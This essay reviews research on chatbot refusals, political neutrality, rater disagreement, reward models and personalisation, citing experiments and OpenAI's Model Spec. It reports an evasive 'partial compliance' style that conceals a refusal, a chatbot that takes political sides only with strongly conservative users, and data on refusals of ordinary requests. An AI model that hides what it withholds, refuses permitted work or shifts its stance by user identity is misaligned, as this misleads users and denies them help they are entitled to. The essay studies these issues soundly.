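Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, varied the manner of refusing instead. They gave 480 people in the United States requests along with a benign or malicious motive to imagine. For instance, a participant might ask for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book, or to rework into jokes that would offend people. Participants then rated a response of one of five kinds:

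- a full answer
- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information
- "partial compliance", a vague and general reply that never admits to refusing

People rated the full answer highest, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. They rated flat refusals lowest. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between.

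Participants responded differently to flat and explained refusals, which shows that how a chatbot refuses matters even when the decision is the same. The result for partial compliance is less clear, because partial compliance changes the content as well as the wording. It also hides the fact that the chatbot is holding something back, and participants might have liked it less if they had known. Whether a chatbot may be evasive like this is also a question of values.

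The kind of response also strongly predicted whether participants considered it ethically appropriate, while the motive behind the request made little difference. Raters who call a refusal morally wrong may therefore be reacting partly to its wording. The motive may have mattered little because it was imaginary, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role. Their results are also averages, so they don't measure disagreement.

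### Neutral answers and politics

People of different politics seem to agree more about whether a chatbot should be neutral than about which side it should take. In the ratings described in *AI's Political Architecture*, both parties and independents preferred unslanted answers on average. A party's average doesn't show how many of its members would prefer a one-sided answer, however.

A widely shared preference for neutrality can still be a preference about values. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind those ratings, warns in an article from Stanford's business school that neutral answers could inadvertently reinforce the status quo, which would itself be a slant. Someone campaigning for compulsory voting might reasonably complain that an answer listing the arguments on each side makes the current law look acceptable.

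A chatbot can also be neutral with some users and not with others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked chatbots about abortion on behalf of users with different political identities, and recorded separately whether each answer took a position and which position it took. Google's Gemma declined to take a side in all 900 of its answers. Another chatbot took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but declined to in 97% of its answers to everyone else. Any one of those refusals might look neutral, so raters who judge one pair of responses at a time can't notice that the overall pattern isn't.

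When the questioner pressed Gemma, it replied that the question has no objective answer. This is a philosophical claim, however modest it sounds, and many people on both sides of the abortion debate reject it.

### How automated judges treat contested refusals

Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to choose between responses. *Diverging Preferences* tested how such a judge handles refusals that people disagree about, using MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The first row of the table compares responses that complied with responses that refused. The other rows compare refusals with and without a given feature.

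| Feature of the response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Prescribes some other solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| States clearly that it can't comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The researchers argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when people are likely to disagree. They point out that a developer may reasonably want its chatbot to refuse whenever anyone thinks it should, and that the judge they tested would mark such a chatbot down. But the 68% figure doesn't by itself show a bias. If three of the four human raters preferred compliance, a judge that chose it agreed with the majority.

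The judge's preference for refusals that criticise the user is more surprising. It might reflect length, since a refusal that only says the model can't help is usually short and the comparisons don't control for length.

The researchers also looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses requests from real users. They trained a model on HelpSteer2 scores to predict how likely a response was to receive both the lowest and the highest score, and then read the 50 prompts with the highest predictions. In 21 of them (42%), one response complied and another refused. In all 21 cases, WildBench's automated judge preferred the response that complied.

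That 42% is far above the 4–5% of disputed pairs that the same researchers attributed to comparisons between complying and refusing. Refusals may cause few disagreements overall but many of the sharpest ones. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because no people rated the WildBench responses for the analysis, and the model was only moderately good at detecting disagreement (its AUC was 0.65, and guessing would give 0.5).

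In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) compared automated judges directly with people on about 50,000 pairs from Arena. People declared ties much more often than the judges did, so the table gives wins per 100 losses.

| Type of response | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 109 | 105 | 109 |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 112 | 101 | 100 |
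| Refusal on ethical grounds | 16 | 62 | 46 |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 35 | 45 | 37 |

The judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than users did, but these refusals still lost more often than they won. This is consistent with the MultiPref results, where the judge also usually favoured compliance.

The users' column helps separate the effect of refusing from the effect of tone. Answers with an ethical disclaimer did about as well as ordinary ones. After Pasch adjusted for length and other differences, a disclaimer lowered a response's win rate by about 6 percentage points, while an ethical refusal lowered it by 32. Users therefore seem to have minded not getting an answer far more than hearing moral reservations. A technical refusal, such as one that cites a lack of current data, lowered the win rate by 20 points. The 12-point difference between the two kinds of refusal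 could reflect a dislike of moralising, but they also follow different requests.

### Two ways to classify them

The best argument for counting refusals and hedging as style is that a chatbot can express the same decision in many ways, and people react to the differences. Nahar and colleagues' experiment also supports this view, since participants disliked non-answers to questions that didn't involve anyone's values. If we counted every complaint about an evasive chatbot as a disagreement over values, we would exaggerate how far people's values differ.

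The argument for counting refusals and hedging as matters of values is that a refusal determines what people can get help with. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as embedding moral and ethical judgments. Researchers also treat votes about refusals differently from votes about style. Movva and colleagues regard Arena votes that prefer an unsafe answer to a refusal as misaligned. They reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a reward model on the altered data, which raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). They probably would not have reversed votes over a formatting preference, such as the type of list.

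Each argument is partly right. A decision to decline on moral grounds, or to stay out of a moral dispute, is a matter of values, while any apology or scolding that comes with it is mostly a matter of style. A statement that the evidence is uncertain, or that the chatbot lacks the data to answer, is a matter of accuracy. To classify a disagreement, a researcher could rewrite both responses in the same tone and see whether the raters still disagree.

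No one has done this for a large dataset, but the causes listed in *Diverging Preferences* show roughly how much the choice matters. The table below gives shares of all the causes the researchers assigned, not of disputed pairs. It uses only the two refusal categories that describe which responses raters compared (a refusal with a compliant response, or two refusals), to avoid counting refusals twice. Underspecified tasks and errors make up the rest.

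| How refusals count | MultiPref: style | MultiPref: values | HelpSteer2: style | HelpSteer2: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All as style | 76% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Decision as values, wording as style | 72% | 4% | 68% | 3% |
| All as values | 58% | 18% | 68% | 3% |

Style is the largest category however we classify refusals and hedging. In HelpSteer2, the classification hardly matters because so few disagreements involved refusals. In MultiPref, the share for values ranges from zero to almost a fifth, depending mostly on how we classify comparisons between two refusals. The middle row counts all of these comparisons as style, which is too simple. For example, the two replies about whether Latinos are privileged differed in what they asserted as well as in tone.

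Classifying refusals as values or as style would matter much more for a set of contentious prompts. At least 21 of the 50 WildBench prompts with the highest predicted disagreement involve a dispute over values if the decision to refuse is a matter of values. Treating that decision as style would instead make those 21 prompts evidence that people disagree mainly about style.

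## Should a chatbot adapt to differences of taste but not to differences of values?

Adapting to users' taste in style seems fairly safe, as long as accuracy stays the same for everyone. Adapting to their values is riskier, and it is much easier to justify when users have asked for it than when the chatbot guesses. Standard training adapts to neither, since it usually reduces disagreement among raters to a single preferred response, whether they differed over bullet points or abortion.

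### How reward models treat disagreement

Suppose three of four raters prefer response A and the fourth prefers B. If the developer trains on the majority's choice, the pair counts as a win for A, just as it would if all four had agreed. *Diverging Preferences* measured the effect by training small reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority's choice or every rater's verdict. The table shows the average probability the models assigned to a rater choosing the higher-scored response. A model that scored both responses equally would assign 50%.

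| Test pairs | MultiPref: majority's choice | MultiPref: every verdict | HelpSteer2: majority's choice | HelpSteer2: every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

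In MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices was as confident about pairs that divided raters as about pairs they agreed on, and it was most confident when raters had strong preferences on both sides. It was less confident about ties, so it could to some extent identify pairs of equally good responses, but not pairs that different people would rank in opposite orders.

Training on every verdict lowered the model's confidence on all kinds of pairs. Its confidence was 66% on pairs where raters diverged, which isn't too high, since a three-to-one split would justify 75%. But it was hardly more confident (67%) on pairs where all the raters agreed. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn the majority's taste in formatting and the majority's side in a moral dispute in the same way, with no sign that anyone had disagreed.

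Automated judges have a similar weakness. One language model picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. This makes it harder for developers to adopt a fixed policy for cases where people disagree. For example, a chatbot can respond to an ambiguous request by covering several interpretations or by asking the user what they meant. The researchers consider both approaches reasonable, but an automated judge gave the first an average score of 8.5 out of 10 and the second 6.9.

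### Predicting disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* proposes a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response: the average score that raters would give it (μ) and the variance of their scores (σ²). If we pick a rater at random, the difference between their scores for A and B then follows a bell curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between a rater's two scores. The researchers set it higher for pairs that more raters called a tie, because people tend to score similar responses alike. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares of each verdict match the actual shares as closely as possible.

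In the invented example below, A's average score is one point higher than B's in both rows. An ordinary reward model could record only that gap, but the variance shows that raters would disagree about the second pair.

| Standard deviation of the difference | B significantly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
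| 2 | 11% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 40% |

To find contested pairs, the researchers calculated

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ determines how much the spread counts. A low value means that the averages are close compared with the spread, so raters will probably disagree. The new model's AUC for telling contested pairs from agreed ones was 0.615 on MultiPref. A standard model trained on majority choices scored 0.458, which is slightly worse than guessing. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 0.582 and 0.482. The new model was also just as good at predicting which response raters would choose.

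This is an improvement, but the new model would still put a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order nearly 40% of the time. The test also included only 74 strongly contested MultiPref pairs, so the true rate of correct ordering could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.70.

A more basic limitation is that you can't tell from the variance why people disagree. An answer might have a high variance because it is full of emoji or because it supports compulsory voting. A developer might offer a setting for emoji, but would probably want to rewrite the political answer to cover both sides. The model also had few disputes over values to learn from, since MultiPref and HelpSteer2 consist mostly of everyday requests. It may therefore be better at predicting disagreement over an answer's length than over its politics.

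### What adapting to taste could achieve

Fradkin and colleagues used their model of Arena votes to predict how much users would gain if a platform adapted to their tastes. They simulated users with different tastes and compared several strategies against a baseline of always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average appeal of the ten models they considered.

| Strategy | Predicted win rate |
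|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten models' responses, knowing only the prompt | 54% |
| Pick the best of ten, knowing the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
| The same, after learning the user's tastes from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| Tell Gemini the user's tastes in an instruction | 68% |
| Pick from six models' responses, with and without such instructions | 77% |

Most of the gain from picking among ten models came from knowing the user. Each user's instructions listed up to four of their strongest tastes, such as a preference for concise answers or for tables. Instructions written for one user did not help the average user, who would prefer the resulting response 49% of the time.

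The same choice model selected the responses and predicted how much users would like them, so any mistake in it would affect both steps. No real people judged these strategies. Links account for 42% of the gain from instructions. If users placed no value on links, the win rate for instructions would fall from 68% to 61%. The predictions also assume that people's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. Among real users in *PRISM-X*, however, adapting to individuals added little.

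Adapting to everything that votes reveal is also risky. The strategy with the 65% win rate adjusts for how much each simulated user cares about accuracy, so accuracy counts for nothing with users who give it no weight. But real users who vote as if accuracy does not matter may just be unable to spot mistakes, and they have not asked for wrong advice. A platform could avoid this by giving accuracy the same weight for everyone and adapting only to style. The instructions to Gemini came close to this, since they mentioned only tastes in style, and changes in accuracy contributed little to their predicted benefit.

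### Can reward models follow a user's values?

To adapt to values, a system must predict which answer fits a person's beliefs. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether reward models can do this. The study combined 18 people's responses to the World Values Survey, about 200 statements each, with every mix of four style preferences: long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. For 24 prompts from PRISM, GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers with opposing values, then rewrote them in different styles. Six reward models, including four language models acting as judges, had to choose the answer each user would prefer.

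The best model's accuracy was 42% with no information about the user, about 75% with the full profile, and over 99% with only the relevant parts of the profile. The last figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly when given those parts. Still, the gap suggests that models had trouble finding the few relevant statements among 200. The language models benefited more from information about values, while reward models trained on preference data did better with style.

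In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style. When the models weren't told which mattered more, they favoured style by an average of about 33 percentage points. They still favoured it when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style, so the length of the values section doesn't explain the result. A system that tries to match both could therefore match a user's preferred style while failing to match their values.

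These models were mostly small and are out of date, so current ones may well be more accurate. Higher accuracy wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that the test counts the answer closer to the user's values as the correct one. A religious person who asks "Should I believe in God?" may want the best arguments on both sides, much as Republicans and Democrats on average preferred unslanted political answers.

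In one published example, GPT-4.1 mini predicted that a user would prefer an answer opposing abortion, partly because the user wanted children to learn religious faith and held traditional views on family roles. The prediction matched the user's profile, but many people with those beliefs support abortion rights, so a chatbot that reasoned this way would also stereotype some of its users.

### Keeping values the same for everyone

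The main worry about adapting to values is that it could create echo chambers, in which people mostly hear their own views repeated. If a chatbot told supporters of compulsory voting that voting is a duty and told opponents that it is a freedom, both might think an independent source had confirmed their view. Newspaper readers usually know their paper's politics and can compare it with another paper, but a chatbot's users might not know that other people were getting different answers.

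Ghate and colleagues warn that techniques for following users' values could also push people towards particular ideological positions. They argue that companies should get explicit permission before building profiles of users' values, and let people inspect and delete theirs. The warning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, since neither they nor Fradkin and colleagues followed real users over time to see whether adaptation changed anyone's beliefs.

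One proposal is to adapt only to features chosen in advance, as Movva and colleagues did with prose and lists. In terms of taste weights, a user's predicted preference becomes

d_i = Σ_(chosen k) w_ik Δx_k + Σ_(other k) w̄_k Δx_k

where w_ik is the user's own weight and w̄_k is a weight that everyone shares. The developer can publish the list of chosen features, and people can object if something on it looks political.

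The developer still has to measure the value-laden features, or it may mistake political tastes for tastes in style. Suppose that longer responses in a dataset also lean left, with 0.3 more units of left-leaning content for each extra unit of length. Two users both have a weight of 0.2 on length, but one has a weight of 2 on left-leaning content and the other has a weight of −2. If the developer measures only length, the first user's weight on it will appear to be about 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and the second's about 0.2 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.4. The chatbot would then write long answers for the first user and short answers for the second, although they like length equally. If long answers still leaned left, the first user would also get more left-leaning answers than the second.

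Shared values aren't necessarily neutral, either. Without any information about the user, the reward models in *EVALUESTEER* leaned towards secular answers, such as those that treated God as unimportant. A developer that used these models to train a chatbot and refused to adapt it to anyone would give religious users a secular chatbot. This is a reason to correct the default and, some people would say, to let users change it.

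### Style that carries values

A deeper objection is that some matters of style are also matters of value. People disagree about whether it is polite to contradict someone directly, partly because they disagree about how much honesty matters compared with sparing someone's feelings. Someone who asks for plain speaking may want a chatbot to call their behaviour selfish, not just to use shorter words. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of conflict in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Its guidance tells the chatbot to be warm but not to lie, which rules out white lies.

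The answers in *EVALUESTEER* show how easily a change of style can alter substance. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning of each answer, but for the confident versions they also told it to present arguments as established facts instead of opinions. Presenting an argument about abortion that way changes what the answer asserts. A warm answer about belief in God includes the line "whatever path you choose, it's about what makes your heart sing". This is encouraging, but it also implies that what matters about religion is whether it makes people happy, and many believers and atheists would disagree.

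The objection applies much more to warmth and confidence than to tables and emoji. A developer could test each setting by asking the chatbot the same contested questions with the setting high and low, and having raters identify the position in each answer. If the position changed, the developer would have to revise the setting or treat it as a choice about values.

### Letting users steer values

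Another view is that adults should be able to choose a chatbot's perspective, just as they choose a newspaper. A student preparing for a debate needs a one-sided case, and a religious user may want advice that takes their faith for granted. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

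OpenAI's Model Spec therefore combines fixed rules with defaults. Users can't override the rules against serious harm, such as helping someone make a bomb. They can override many other behaviours, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that its defaults won't suit every user. As OpenAI explained in March 2026, the defaults have two levels of protection:

- **Tone and style** can change in response to implicit cues. A chatbot might become more casual with someone who writes casually.
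- **Truthfulness and objectivity** can change only if someone explicitly asks. A chatbot shouldn't start giving conservative answers just because a user sounds conservative.

Users may also ask for a particular point of view, within safety limits. They could already do this under the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists that version's rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The chatbot was supposed to assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, but users could override either rule.

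Requiring an explicit request addresses the most troubling echo chambers, those that users don't know they are in, but it doesn't help people who deliberately ask for one or who forget an instruction they wrote a year ago. Giving truthfulness and political objectivity the same protection is also odd, because the reasons for letting people choose a perspective don't justify letting them choose their own facts. OpenAI has since given more attention to facts, with an August update that clarified how the chatbot should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

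The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company says the models don't yet follow it fully. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts the company's announcements, the new version adds guidance on memory and personalisation and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. The two levels of protection may therefore work differently now.

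### What ChatGPT's settings cover

ChatGPT's menus let users adapt its style but not its values. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, and says that they don't affect the chatbot's capabilities. Users can choose more or less of each, or keep the default. OpenAI introduced these settings in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. A month earlier it had added personalities such as Professional, Candid and Quirky. None of these options sets a moral or political position, though a candid chatbot might criticise a user's plans more readily.

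Users can also write custom instructions in their own words, which could include a request for a political perspective. ChatGPT can save memories of what a user has said, and OpenAI says a memory can override a chosen personality, for instance if it records that the user prefers serious, professional responses.

When a chatbot stores memories about a user, it becomes harder to tell an explicit request from a guess. "Answer from a Catholic perspective" is a request, but "the user goes to Mass on Sundays" is only a fact about the user. That fact could reasonably affect which restaurants the chatbot suggests for a Friday in Lent. If it also changed what the chatbot said about abortion, the chatbot would be adapting to values it had only inferred.

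### Deciding values collectively

A third approach is to let the public decide what values a chatbot should have. OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback, including the collective alignment work that produced CoVal, but its staff still approve the final text of the Model Spec. People who dislike a default may accept it more readily if it came from a fair public process rather than a company's preferences.

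Collective decisions can hide disagreement, just as a reward model trained on majority choices does, or CoVal's short version does by dropping conflicting criteria. If 70% of people want one answer on abortion and 30% want the opposite, a vote selects only the majority's answer. The result also depends on who takes part, and a fair sample of Americans might choose different defaults from a fair sample of Indians.

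A vote on procedure may be more workable than a vote on the answers. People who disagree about abortion could still agree that a chatbot should give the best arguments on each side, give everyone the same facts, and take a perspective only when a user asks for it. The public could also decide which requests go too far. People would still disagree about whether a particular answer is balanced, as Republicans and Democrats do, so the developer would need to publish the rules and have people with different politics check the answers.
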